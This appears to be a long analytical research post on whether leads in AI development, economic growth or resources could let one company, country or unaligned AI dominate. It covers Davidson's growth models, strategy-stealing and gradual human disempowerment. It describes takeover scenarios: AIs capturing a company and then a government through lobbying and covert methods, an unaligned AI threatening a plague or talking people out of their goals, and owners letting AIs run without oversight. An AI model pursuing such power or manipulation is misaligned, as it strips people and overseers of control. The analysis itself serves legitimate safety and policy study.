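In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still stood by two premises of his argument: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during a gradual takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that leads of that length are fairly common today and could well occur in AI. He admitted he hadn't investigated either in detail. Grace's summary of Bostrom gives some support to the second premise, since the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead.

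Kokotajlo gave up the premise that there is a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. He had listed several advantages a leader has, such as drawing in talent, investment and users' data, and lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. These would now have to be very strong to make up for the automatic shrinkage of the lead. One reader thought the correction only adjusted the time margins. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still end in domination, but said the corrected argument led to something close to the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get far enough ahead.

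He still thought domination was probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology. He also suggested that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. The calculation above is less favourable. If the other 70% is public, a company with a three-year lead gets only a fifth of the way to domination after a tenfold speed-up and two-fifths after a hundredfold one. With the hundredfold speed-up, it would have needed to start about seven and a half years ahead. His guess is more plausible if rivals also keep their discoveries secret, because more of the leader's progress then comes from its own work.

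Kokotajlo also thought that he and Christiano might have been talking past each other about companies and states. He was imagining a company that takes over the United States government rather than one that fights it. The company would do this through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology and perhaps some covert methods, usually after AIs had taken over the company itself. Such a company would acquire a state's lead without having to build one, and the relevant lead would be its advantage in persuasion and intrigue. Neither the warships of 1860 nor a count of ideas gives an estimate of how large that advantage would have to be.

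## Whether faster growth lets the leader outgrow everyone else

A leader that grew faster than everyone else for long enough might not have to fight anyone or win over a government. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson concludes that it probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. The analysis leaves out military responses, and Davidson calls it speculative.

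### When a fixed delay keeps costing more

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. In the model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output $Y$:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t} = \frac{1}{k(T-t)}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{kY_0}.$$

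Here $Y_0$ is starting output, $k$ is a constant, and $T$ is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. A real economy would have to leave the curve before then. Every country is on the same curve, with larger ones further along it, so being larger is equivalent to having started earlier.

Now let B follow the same path as A, but a time $d$ later. The gap between them is whatever A gained during the last stretch of length $d$:

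$$\ln\frac{A(t)}{B(t)} = \int_{t-d}^{t} g(s)\,ds,$$

where $g$ is A's growth rate. If $g$ is constant, the integral is always $gd$ and the delay is a one-off reduction. If $g$ keeps rising, the gap keeps widening, even though B is never more than $d$ behind. On Davidson's curve, when A has a time $\tau$ left before $T$, B's share is $\tau/(2\tau+d)$. For a one-month delay, this gives the following.

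| Time left before $T$ | A's size compared with a year before $T$ | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 48% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 43% |
| 1 month | 12 times | 33% |
| 1 week | about 50 times | 16% |
| 3 days | 120 times | 8% |

If A had kept the growth rate it had twelve months before $T$, B would have stayed at 48%. A one-month pause moves B's curve back by a month whether it comes a year or a week before $T$. B therefore has the same 8% three days before $T$ in both cases, although the effect of an early pause takes longer to appear.

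B's share keeps falling only while growth accelerates. If A's growth rate stopped rising a month before $T$, when A was doubling every three weeks, B's share would fall from 33% to 27% over the following month and then hold. If both instead hit the same ceiling, B would reach it a month after A, and its share would return to 50%.

In Davidson's example, a country whose output is 50% larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If both economies eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has over 99% of their combined output. AI developers' leads are much shorter than 14 years. For a one-month lead to amount to seven doublings, whatever the developers are competing over would have to double about every four days.

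### Half of the world's output

If a country trades, its growth depends on more than its own output. Davidson treats countries that trade freely as one economy, so the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else traded among themselves, then under the formula its output would have risen by only 50% by the time the rest of the world's output became infinite.

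A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, because it can then refuse to trade and still outgrow everybody. Davidson's equation also determines how far it has to grow. If a leader starts with a share $s$ of world output and multiplies its output by $G$, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's becomes

$$1 + G\,\frac{2s-1}{1-s}.$$

| Leader's starting share | Share after growing 10-fold | After 100-fold | After 1,000-fold |
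|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the formula, the leader's share depends on the factor by which it can multiply its output before the acceleration ends, not on how fast it grows. A leader that starts with a bare majority has to multiply its output by thousands to reach 99%.

Davidson thinks the United States could produce well over half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now 1 to 3, also rose eightfold, the American share would be about 70%. The same calculation gives China about two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, since its rise took four centuries and it never came close to half. An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already start with about 50.5%, by Davidson's figures.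 But from that share the bloc's output would have to grow nearly 5,000-fold to reach 99% of the world's, so it would first need an early lead in AI to raise its share.

An alliance might also split. In Davidson's example, 51 out of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never form the bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

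Refusing to trade would also set the leader back. No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave shares unchanged, and argues that a short setback is worth accepting for dominance once economies double every year or faster. That argument depends on every country losing the same fraction of its output. If a leader with 70% of world output lost two thirds of it while the rest of the world lost nothing, its share would drop to 44% and the others would outgrow it. Davidson considers a gradual break more likely, and adds that a leader able to win alone could get better trade terms by threatening to leave.

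In an earlier comment, a forum user argued that trade is a more basic obstacle to outgrowing everyone else. Growth is much easier with trade, the commenter said, but if both sides gain equally in absolute terms, an economy can grow much faster than the rest of the world only while it is small. The fast-growing Asian economies of the late twentieth century slowed down once their incomes approached those of rich countries. The carmaker Tesla grew by 50% a year for a decade from a tiny share of the market, and the commenter expected it to slow down for the same reason. A country that refused to trade would avoid this limit but lose to those that did trade.

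If the gains from trade are split equally, each side's share of output moves towards half. For example, if a leader produces 70 units and the rest of the world produces 30, and each gains 100, the leader's share falls from 70% to 57%. But the gains may not be split equally. Davidson thinks the natural deal would divide them in proportion to size, leaving shares unchanged, and notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output. A country with the only superhuman AI might take far more than its proportional share.

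Davidson doubts that the leader would take nearly all of it. American AIs would be most valuable when directing workers and factories, and most of those are in other countries. If several American companies competed to advise German manufacturers, the Germans might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany. One reader compared this with European expansion after 1500. Most raw materials and labour were outside Europe then too, and European companies competed with one another, yet Europe took most of the gains. The comparison shows that physical inputs don't guarantee bargaining power, though Europe's military power contributed a lot to the result.

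### How quickly rivals can copy

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy what others had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

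Each American company gains by selling abroad, while the whole country bears the loss of relative power. To prevent that loss, the government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer, and many Americans would object to shutting out friendly democracies. Davidson therefore expects such an effort mainly in two situations. In one, a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. In the other, the United States and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries, an effort that export controls on AI chips have begun.

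Kokotajlo disagreed that it would take much effort. He returned to a part of his 2019 argument that he had never withdrawn, that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If one country's technology advances 100 times as fast as normal, its rivals' engineers still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it is obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, because no human would hold the important secrets once AIs did the research.

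Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since the copier has AIs too and starts with more clues. He also thought more knowledge spreads through sales and publications than through spying. Kokotajlo, however, had in mind a country with superintelligent AI facing rivals without it. He agreed that copying might become nearly 100 times as fast if the rivals had equally good AIs.

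Adding copying to Davidson's equation makes the difference precise. Let $x$ be the logarithm of A's size divided by B's, $g$ be A's growth rate, and $c$ be the rate at which copying closes the gap. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,(1-e^{-x}) - c\,x.$$

If the copying rate $c$ stays at human speed, the leader's growth rate $g$ eventually far exceeds it and B's share goes to zero, as Kokotajlo says. If $c$ rises in proportion to $g$, B's share settles at a level that depends on how much of the logarithmic gap between A and B copying alone would close each time A doubles. If it would close half, B catches up completely. At 40%, B settles at about a third of the total, at 30% at 18%, and at 20% at 5%.

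The rest of the exchange was about how long rivals would lack equally good AI. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software takeoff, a six-month lead could be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and accepted that Germany might then be unable to copy the leader's AI in time. But AI software can't improve at that pace indefinitely. Once it slowed down, Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's, and could still catch up if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo thought the leader would have over half of the useful economy by then. Davidson agreed that this would be enough, so their disagreement, which had earlier been about espionage, was now about how quickly machines could build more machines. He doubted that factories and robots could double every three months or less so soon.

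Existing companies could also slow the leader down. ASML might refuse to cooperate without a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could buy the company, persuade its employees to leave, hack it or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson replied that the most valuable knowledge is on offline machines and in people's heads, and that replacing ASML would take months even with its suppliers' help. He thought the leader's best option was to stop anyone else from building superintelligent AI for years, so that ASML would have nobody else to wait for. This might involve sabotage, in which case the leader would no longer be winning without attacking anyone.

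### Ten years late in adopting AI

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, uses the same integral in a calculation about poor countries. It notes that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. The essay argues that AI will widen such gaps again, because replacing workers with machines saves less where wages are lower, and poorer countries have less money, electricity and equipment for using the machines. It compares the effect to cyclists thirty seconds apart who reach a descent. Like Kokotajlo's two cars on the ramp, they get further apart in distance but stay thirty seconds apart.

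Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, supplies the mathematics. As machines take over more tasks, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. Poorer countries get the same boost of 16 percentage points 10 years later. Compared with a country that got the boost at once, a delayed country falls behind by the amount of extra growth that it has yet to receive. The gap widens until year 25, when both have the full boost, and then stays at

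$$e^{0.16 \times 10} \approx 4.95.$$

The delayed country ends with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. If two groups started with equal incomes and only one was delayed, the delayed group would end with 17% of their combined income.

The result depends heavily on how much of the economy machines can take over and how long the delay lasts. These are the final ratios from Latham-Proença's formulas.

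| Remaining human tasks that machines take over | Final growth rate | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

The ten-year delay is a guess based on history. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow adopters six to eight years after fast ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technology less intensively. The delay can also be estimated from costs. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in the poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, automation becomes profitable there about ten years later.

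The cost estimate matters for Kokotajlo's argument because faster progress also shortens the delay in this model. If machine costs halved every year and a half, the ten-year delay would shrink to five, and the final ratio would fall from 5.0 to 2.2 unless growth also sped up. If growth and the fall in costs both doubled in speed, the ratio would still be 5.0. A fast takeoff is worse for followers only to the extent that part of the delay doesn't shrink as growth speeds up. As obstacles of this kind, Latham-Proença names power supplies, skills, scarce foreign currency and a limited supply of machines, which sellers would offer first to high-wage countries. Apart from skills, these have little to do with how fast people can learn or steal an idea.

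Latham-Proença assumes that the delayed country eventually gets the whole boost, but admits that it may not. If the leading economies automated everything and a poorer one automated only 75% of its remaining tasks, they would grow at 18% and 12.1% respectively, and the poorer country's relative income would keep falling, halving about every 12 years. Mali's record over two centuries makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Coefficient Giving also considers the opposite case, in which followers grow faster than the leaders after the transition and close the gap. That would require growth to come mostly from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which have owners and prices.

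### How long growth can keep accelerating

In Latham-Proença's model, the growth rate rises and then levels off, while in Davidson's it keeps rising. The two models differ in what the machines improve. If machines only make more machines of the same kind, output grows in proportion to the stock of machines, and the growth rate is high but constant. The rate keeps rising only if extra output also keeps improving the technology. For a single delay to become a continuing loss, an economy would therefore need both automated factories and research that speeds up faster than new discoveries get harder to find.

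AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. Damon Binder gives about the same figure on a Forethought podcast, also based on such accounts. At a steady yearly doubling, a one-month delay permanently leaves B with 49%, and a one-year delay with a third. Binder does not regard raw materials as a hard barrier, but he does discuss physical limits on the speed of growth. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. At that speed, a one-month delay leaves B with almost nothing, even under the relative-power rule.

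The acceleration might also be small or never happen. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. With a boost that small, a ten-year delay would cost a country about 5% of its income. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation predicts that AI will speed up technological progress, but that growth will be orders of magnitude below the explosive forecasts. It attributes those forecasts to the growth models that Davidson and others chose.

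These limits are less reassuring because a leader might not need 99% to dominate. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's output could mean a thirty-year advantage in technology, enough for military dominance. A leader with twice its rival's output has about two thirds of the two countries' combined output. On Davidson's equation, a leader starting at 60% would reach that share once its output had doubled.

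Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. Suppose it monopolised the best AI, bought $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to match it. At Davidson's own estimate of one doubling a year just after AGI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. After a reader asked why the nine months should start so early, Davidson moved the start to the end of the software takeoff, when the company would have better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. Davidson now finds the scenario more plausible but would still bet against it.

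### Resources in space

Davidson's other argument is that laggards would catch up if growth reached a limit, unless the leader had taken the resources that set that limit. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could have about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. That would be enough for about thirty doublings of output if nothing else ran short.

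Countries might divide these resources in proportion to their output. A leader that temporarily had 90% of output would then keep 90% permanently. The division would not make shares more unequal, but it would preserve a lead that would otherwise have closed. So a delay that would do B little long-run harm under a common ceiling could do it great harm if the division happened while A was furthest ahead.

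The other possibility is that the first to arrive takes nearly everything. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could get over 90% of the solar system's resources, and leaves the answer open. In the race models, a 90% share would require a decisiveness of about 5.4. The country would get exactly 60% at a decisiveness of 1 and about 77% at 3. Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they saw this coming. A promise to respect their sovereignty might persuade them to allow it, but only if they believed that a country with more than 90% of all resources would keep its word.

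## Whether staying in control is a one-off or a lasting cost

The two LessWrong commenters left open whether a team that keeps its humans in charge loses ground once or continually. Christiano (2019) defends the first position at greater length in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, explaining why people who start with most of the world's resources might keep most of them, and why an unaligned AI's advantages might take only a fixed share from them. Kulveit and colleagues defend the second in the gradual disempowerment paper, arguing that people would go on losing ground because companies, governments and cultures serve people only while they depend on them.

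### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano argues that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and that each group could pursue influence as effectively as the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep about 99%. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can decide later what to use it for, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

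The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action, some unknown fact about the world also affects the result, and the players' shares always add up to 1. Swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for a whole number $k > 1$, and knows how the outsiders choose their actions. The coalition forms $k-1$ groups, each as large as the outsiders combined, and each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the outsiders. All $k$ groups then expect the same share, so the outsiders can expect at most $1/k$ and the coalition at least $(k-1)/k$. For example, a coalition with 99% of the players ($k = 100$) can expect at least 99% of the total. The groups don't have to coordinate with one another, and the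 result holds whatever the unknown fact is.

The share a coalition can guarantee itself rises in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players can be sure of only half, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with nearly two thirds can't get more than half. A coalition with less than half the players can be sure of nothing. Taylor illustrates this with a game that divides everything among the players who chose the most popular action. A coalition with 51% picks one of a thousand actions at random, and all its members choose it. Outsiders almost never guess the same action, so the coalition takes nearly everything and the other 49% get almost nothing.

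This game is perfectly symmetric and winner-takes-all. If each unit of power counts as a player, a company that pauses for a month and drops from 50% to 47% loses the guarantee altogether. Strategy-stealing protects humanity in Christiano's example because humanity starts with a large majority, but it gives much less protection to a careful developer in a close race.

Taylor also notes that real players start from different positions, so the best way to gain resources varies from player to player. Copying another agent therefore means copying its method of turning its own situation into a plan, and Taylor doesn't know how to extract that method from the agent's actions.

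### When 1% of resources becomes 10% of the influence

Christiano doesn't expect people to keep the full 99%. They spend much of what they have on living well now, while an unaligned AI might spend everything on long-run influence. In Christiano's example, such an AI turns 1% of the resources into 10% of the influence. If the AI starts with a share $a$ and humans devote a fraction $f$ of their resources to the long run, the AI's eventual share is

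$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)f},$$

so the example implies that humans devote about 9% of their resources to the long run. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. The human resources that do go into the long run can still copy whatever the AI does, and from then on the ratio between the two holds steady.

Whether staying in control is a one-off or a lasting cost depends on who spends. Suppose the AI starts with 1 unit, reinvests everything and keeps doubling. In the first case below, the people who own 9 of the 99 human units also reinvest everything, while all other people spend half of their growth. In the second case, all the people spend half of their growth.

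| Doublings of the AI's resources | AI's share if the owners of 9 units reinvest everything | AI's share if everybody spends half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 24% |
| 20 | 10% | 91% |

After five doublings the two cases still look much the same. In the first, the patient owners keep pace with the AI and the human share settles at 90%, with nearly all of it eventually belonging to them. In the second, nobody keeps pace and the human share eventually falls to zero. The loss is therefore one-off, as Christiano describes, only if some people care about the long run as single-mindedly as the AI does.

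Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could lead to the loss of much of the future's value. If people thought about it long enough, they might conclude that they should have put far more weight on the long run. The share they lost would then be a mistake rather than a deliberate trade-off. Under the formula, if humans devote 1% of their resources to the long run, the AI in Christiano's example ends up with half of the influence, and if they devote 0.1%, it ends up with 91%.

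Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it. He was particularly concerned that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged in the post. If people kept doing this, their share of resources would keep shrinking. If they gave away 2% of their remaining resources every year, and everyone's resources otherwise grew at the same rate, their share would fall from 99% to about 36% in fifty years.

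### How the copying can fail

The post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, the most important of which is alignment. If developers can build capable AIs but can't make them do what people want, an AI with its own goals can build a more capable successor, and people can't safely do the same. People remain at this disadvantage until somebody solves alignment.

Others concern people's weaknesses. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make an equally frightening threat in return because disease can't harm the AI. Shelters and vaccines might deal with this at a roughly fixed cost. An AI could also talk people out of their goals. Each attempt has some chance of success, so the expected loss grows with time unless people's own AIs get better at protecting them. People's values also change from one generation to the next, with or without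 AI, so descendants who inherit influence may not use it as their ancestors wished.

Some readers accept most of this list and conclude that the assumption is more or less false. Christiano uses it more narrowly, as a premise in arguments that a given AI design would turn out acceptably if people could copy an unaligned AI's strategies. Wei Dai thought it would be clearer to call it a goal, since the practical question is whether making it true is a good plan. Wei Dai named two alternatives, which were to get far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising or to persuade governments to cooperate to prevent them.

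### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why institutions serve people today. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A culture whose members couldn't feed themselves would have died out. These systems didn't have to be designed to serve people, because they couldn't run without them. Once AIs do the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears, and anyone who refuses to replace people loses ground to competitors who replace them.

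Keeping people then continually holds back any organisation whose human staff has to grow along with it. The paper also argues that losses in one area speed up losses in others. Money can buy political influence, and a culture that admires efficiency may come to see human decisions as a weakness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result as local delegations that build up and compound, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

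People's bargaining position could also collapse suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose their own mix of humans and AIs. In one case, firms reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. In the other, firms that employ humans survive until all-AI production becomes cheaper and suddenly replaces them. Better coordination among AIs can move the economy from gradual to sudden replacement, so unemployment might rise slowly and then jump. A slow start would then be poor evidence that workers still had years to bargain.

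David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, compares people's future to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely act for them, but these representatives can't always make as much money as humans who pursue only their own growth and security. The monkeys' side slowly becomes a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated.

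Whether the monkeys go broke depends on how fast the rent rises. Suppose a monkey's fund $w$ grows at rate $g$, and its rent starts at $R_0$ a year and grows at rate $h$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = g\,w - R_0\,e^{ht}.$$

If rent rises as fast as the fund, then $w(t) = e^{gt}(w_0 - R_0t)$, and the money runs out after $w_0/R_0$ years, however fast the economy grows. A monkey whose rent starts at 2% of its savings is broke in fifty years. If rent rises more slowly, the fund ends up at a constant fraction

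$$1 - \frac{R_0}{w_0(g-h)}$$

of what it would have been without rent. With the fund growing at 20% a year and rent at 10%, the same monkey loses a fifth of its relative wealth, once.

Food and manufactured goods should get cheaper relative to savings as output grows. But nobody can make more land, so rent is the expense most likely to keep pace with the economy. A monkey that owns its part of the forest, though, pays no rent and profits when land prices rise. It goes broke only if a tax forces it to sell or if it sells too early. Duvenaud's story therefore relies more on the government turning against the monkeys than on the monkeys being unproductive.

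### Owners who want to keep what they have

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that human owners would lose out in the same way. Davidson agrees that wages would disappear but says people would still own the companies and machines, and superhuman AIs could invest on their behalf. The AIs might earn little more than their running costs, since anyone could make more copies, and governments could tax anything beyond that. An owner could compete by letting AIs maximize profit without oversight.

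This is strategy-stealing by one person, and it requires no agreement with anyone else. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become dangerously concentrated, and thinks this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans after developers have solved alignment. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, the LessWrong post about the paper, predicted something similar from today's stock market, where shareholders get most of the surplus even though they have little idea what their companies are doing.

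One reply questioned whether AIs would stay poor. Competition also drives down companies' profits, but some companies still earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build durable advantages. AIs that could keep their earnings might do the same. Davidson thought AI wages would stay too close to running costs for this to happen, which is plausible for ordinary AI workers but much less so for AIs that control a scarce resource.

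Kulveit's main answer was that ownership depends on the state. Property rights last only while governments enforce them, although people in the United States and Britain think of them as stable. Davidson asked why people would depend on that enforcement more than they do now. Another commenter answered for Kulveit that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and set people's incomes as it liked, possibly at zero. Its survey of policies assumes that this doesn't happen, and Davidson's argument about owners needs the same assumption.

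Kulveit also doubted that legal ownership brings real control. The British tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, as its predecessors did from about the 13th century, but the King no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power through a subtle drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after defying their parliaments, and later British kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history supports Kulveit's claim that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is weak evidence that people gradually lose power because an organisation has become more efficient.

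Kulveit and Davidson also meant different things by alignment. Kulveit had in mind AIs that do what their developers want and handle conflicts between those wants tolerably well. A government's AIs might then serve the government as an institution, while its officials approved whatever the AIs proposed. If the AIs were instead loyal to the president personally, Kulveit wrote, the republic would turn into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson then asked why the officials wouldn't notice they were losing power and change the AIs' goals. I think the strongest part of Kulveit's response is the point about whom the AIs serve, because Davidson's argument is weakest there. A company's AIs can follow the wishes of its sole owner, but a democratic state has no owner, and its members may be unable to agree on whose instructions count.

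Davidson expected the leaders of the main states and companies to coordinate, because they are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AIs could warn them. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed, and take back the proceeds afterwards. Davidson then argued the opposite case and found it stronger than expected. An American AI would have to inspect a Chinese AI's training data and code before trusting it to keep a promise, and China wouldn't let an unverified American AI do that. One of the paper's co-authors added that cooperation creates a surplus that nobody knows how to divide, and expected leaders to accept deals in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. Each such deal would put pressure on other leaders to accept one too, because a leader who refuses may not last long enough to benefit from patience.

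How much pressure this creates depends on the payoff rule. If shares persist, a patient leader who refuses the deal has less power for a century and then outlasts the others. If the strongest faction takes everything before the century is over, the patient leader loses and the deal was worth accepting. So an owner who acts alone can keep a share if the AIs do as they are told, the law protects property and no rival can seize everything. Otherwise, owners need one another's cooperation, and Duvenaud thinks it is an open question whether collective action gets easier or harder when everybody gets smarter at once. Keeping a share also doesn't protect an owner's wealth, since an arms race could use up half of everyone's wealth and leave every share unchanged.

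Many people might also never become owners. The commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant replied that the same rules would exclude most AIs. The rules would then favour the few humans with access over everyone else, which is the concentration of power that Davidson predicts.

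### Human approval when everything else speeds up

Davidson's owner competes by not supervising anything. An owner who does supervise pays a price that grows as AI gets faster. Suppose human approvals take up a fraction $h$ of a project's time today, and AI makes everything except the approvals $s$ times as fast. Compared with a rival that skips approvals, the project takes

$$1 + \frac{hs}{1-h}$$

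times as long. If approvals take 1% of the time today, the project is 10% slower than its rival when the other work is ten times as fast. It takes twice as long at a hundredfold speed-up and eleven times as long at a thousandfold one. A human who gives one general instruction a year causes almost no delay.

Wei Dai objected to Christiano that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and will lose to an AI that plans for the long run without making those mistakes. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something like an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, not an instruction to start a car company. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that AIs would be safe and broad ones to argue that they would be competitive. The broader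 the instruction, the less the user can check. Staying in control puts the user at little disadvantage only if the user can trust the AI to interpret a broad instruction correctly.

People currently supervise AI agents badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on people who oversee automated systems and argue that oversight damages the skills it requires. Users who must approve one action after another stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. People who delegate a task for long enough also lose the expertise to step in when something fails, an effect that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

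Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses that make users think, and employers to rotate supervisors, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their skills. These measures take time continually, so effective supervision takes more time than routine approval. An organisation that approves everything by reflex could still be delayed while gaining little control. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't estimate how much business a careful organisation would lose. The studies it relies on also concern agents that still make frequent mistakes, so they don't show what would happen with trustworthy ones. Loss of skill would matter even with trustworthy agents, because owners who no longer understand the work would find it hard to notice if the agents stopped being trustworthy.

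Supervision can sometimes earn a company as much as it costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a model by Athey and colleagues in which workers stop gathering useful information when an AI makes most of the decisions. A company may then do better by leaving decisions to people, even if the AI predicts more accurately. The paper also predicts that as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, profits will move to whoever can verify the results and take responsibility for them. Both effects require people to know or guarantee something that an AI can't. They offset some of a careful company's supervision costs in the early years of a takeoff, but little afterwards.

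There may also be a long stage in which nobody competes against unsupervised AIs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can weaken people's judgement, expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. It also argues that deferring to an AI disempowers someone only if the AI's advice distorts their view of reality or leads them to act against their own values. By that standard, an owner who delegates everything to a trustworthy AI has not been disempowered.

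### Whether aligned AIs keep their share

The 99 groups in Christiano's example need aligned AIs to act for them, and those AIs have to support people as well as compete. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the consequences. In the model, an AI population and a human population divide one unit of resources, and the test is whether people remain at least as well off as they were before AI. People could maintain that standard of living with a tiny share of total power.

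Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the fraction $1-\theta$ that their cooperation adds. If AI makes the resources people hold $s$ times as productive, people need a share of $1/s$ to match their old living standard. With $s=10$ they need 10%, and trade can provide it until the AI can produce 90% of its output alone, provided that 10% is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. People have more leverage if they can damage the AI, but the same damage matters less as the AI's output grows. Once the AI doesn't need people and they can't hurt it, trade doesn't protect them, however rich the economy is.

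People then depend on how much the AI values their welfare. Mohseni measures this by a weight between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ is how much the AI can achieve of its own goal with one unit of resources. An AI that dictates the terms leaves people as well off as before only if the weight is above

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 0.37\,s}.$$

If $\kappa$ and $s$ are equal, the weight must be above 73%, and if $\kappa$ is ten times as large as $s$, above 96%. These percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of units, so only the direction of the change means much. The more the AI can do with resources compared with people, the closer to perfect its alignment has to be. If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's, the requirement stops increasing. The same productivity growth is why Davidson's rich owners take few resources to keep.

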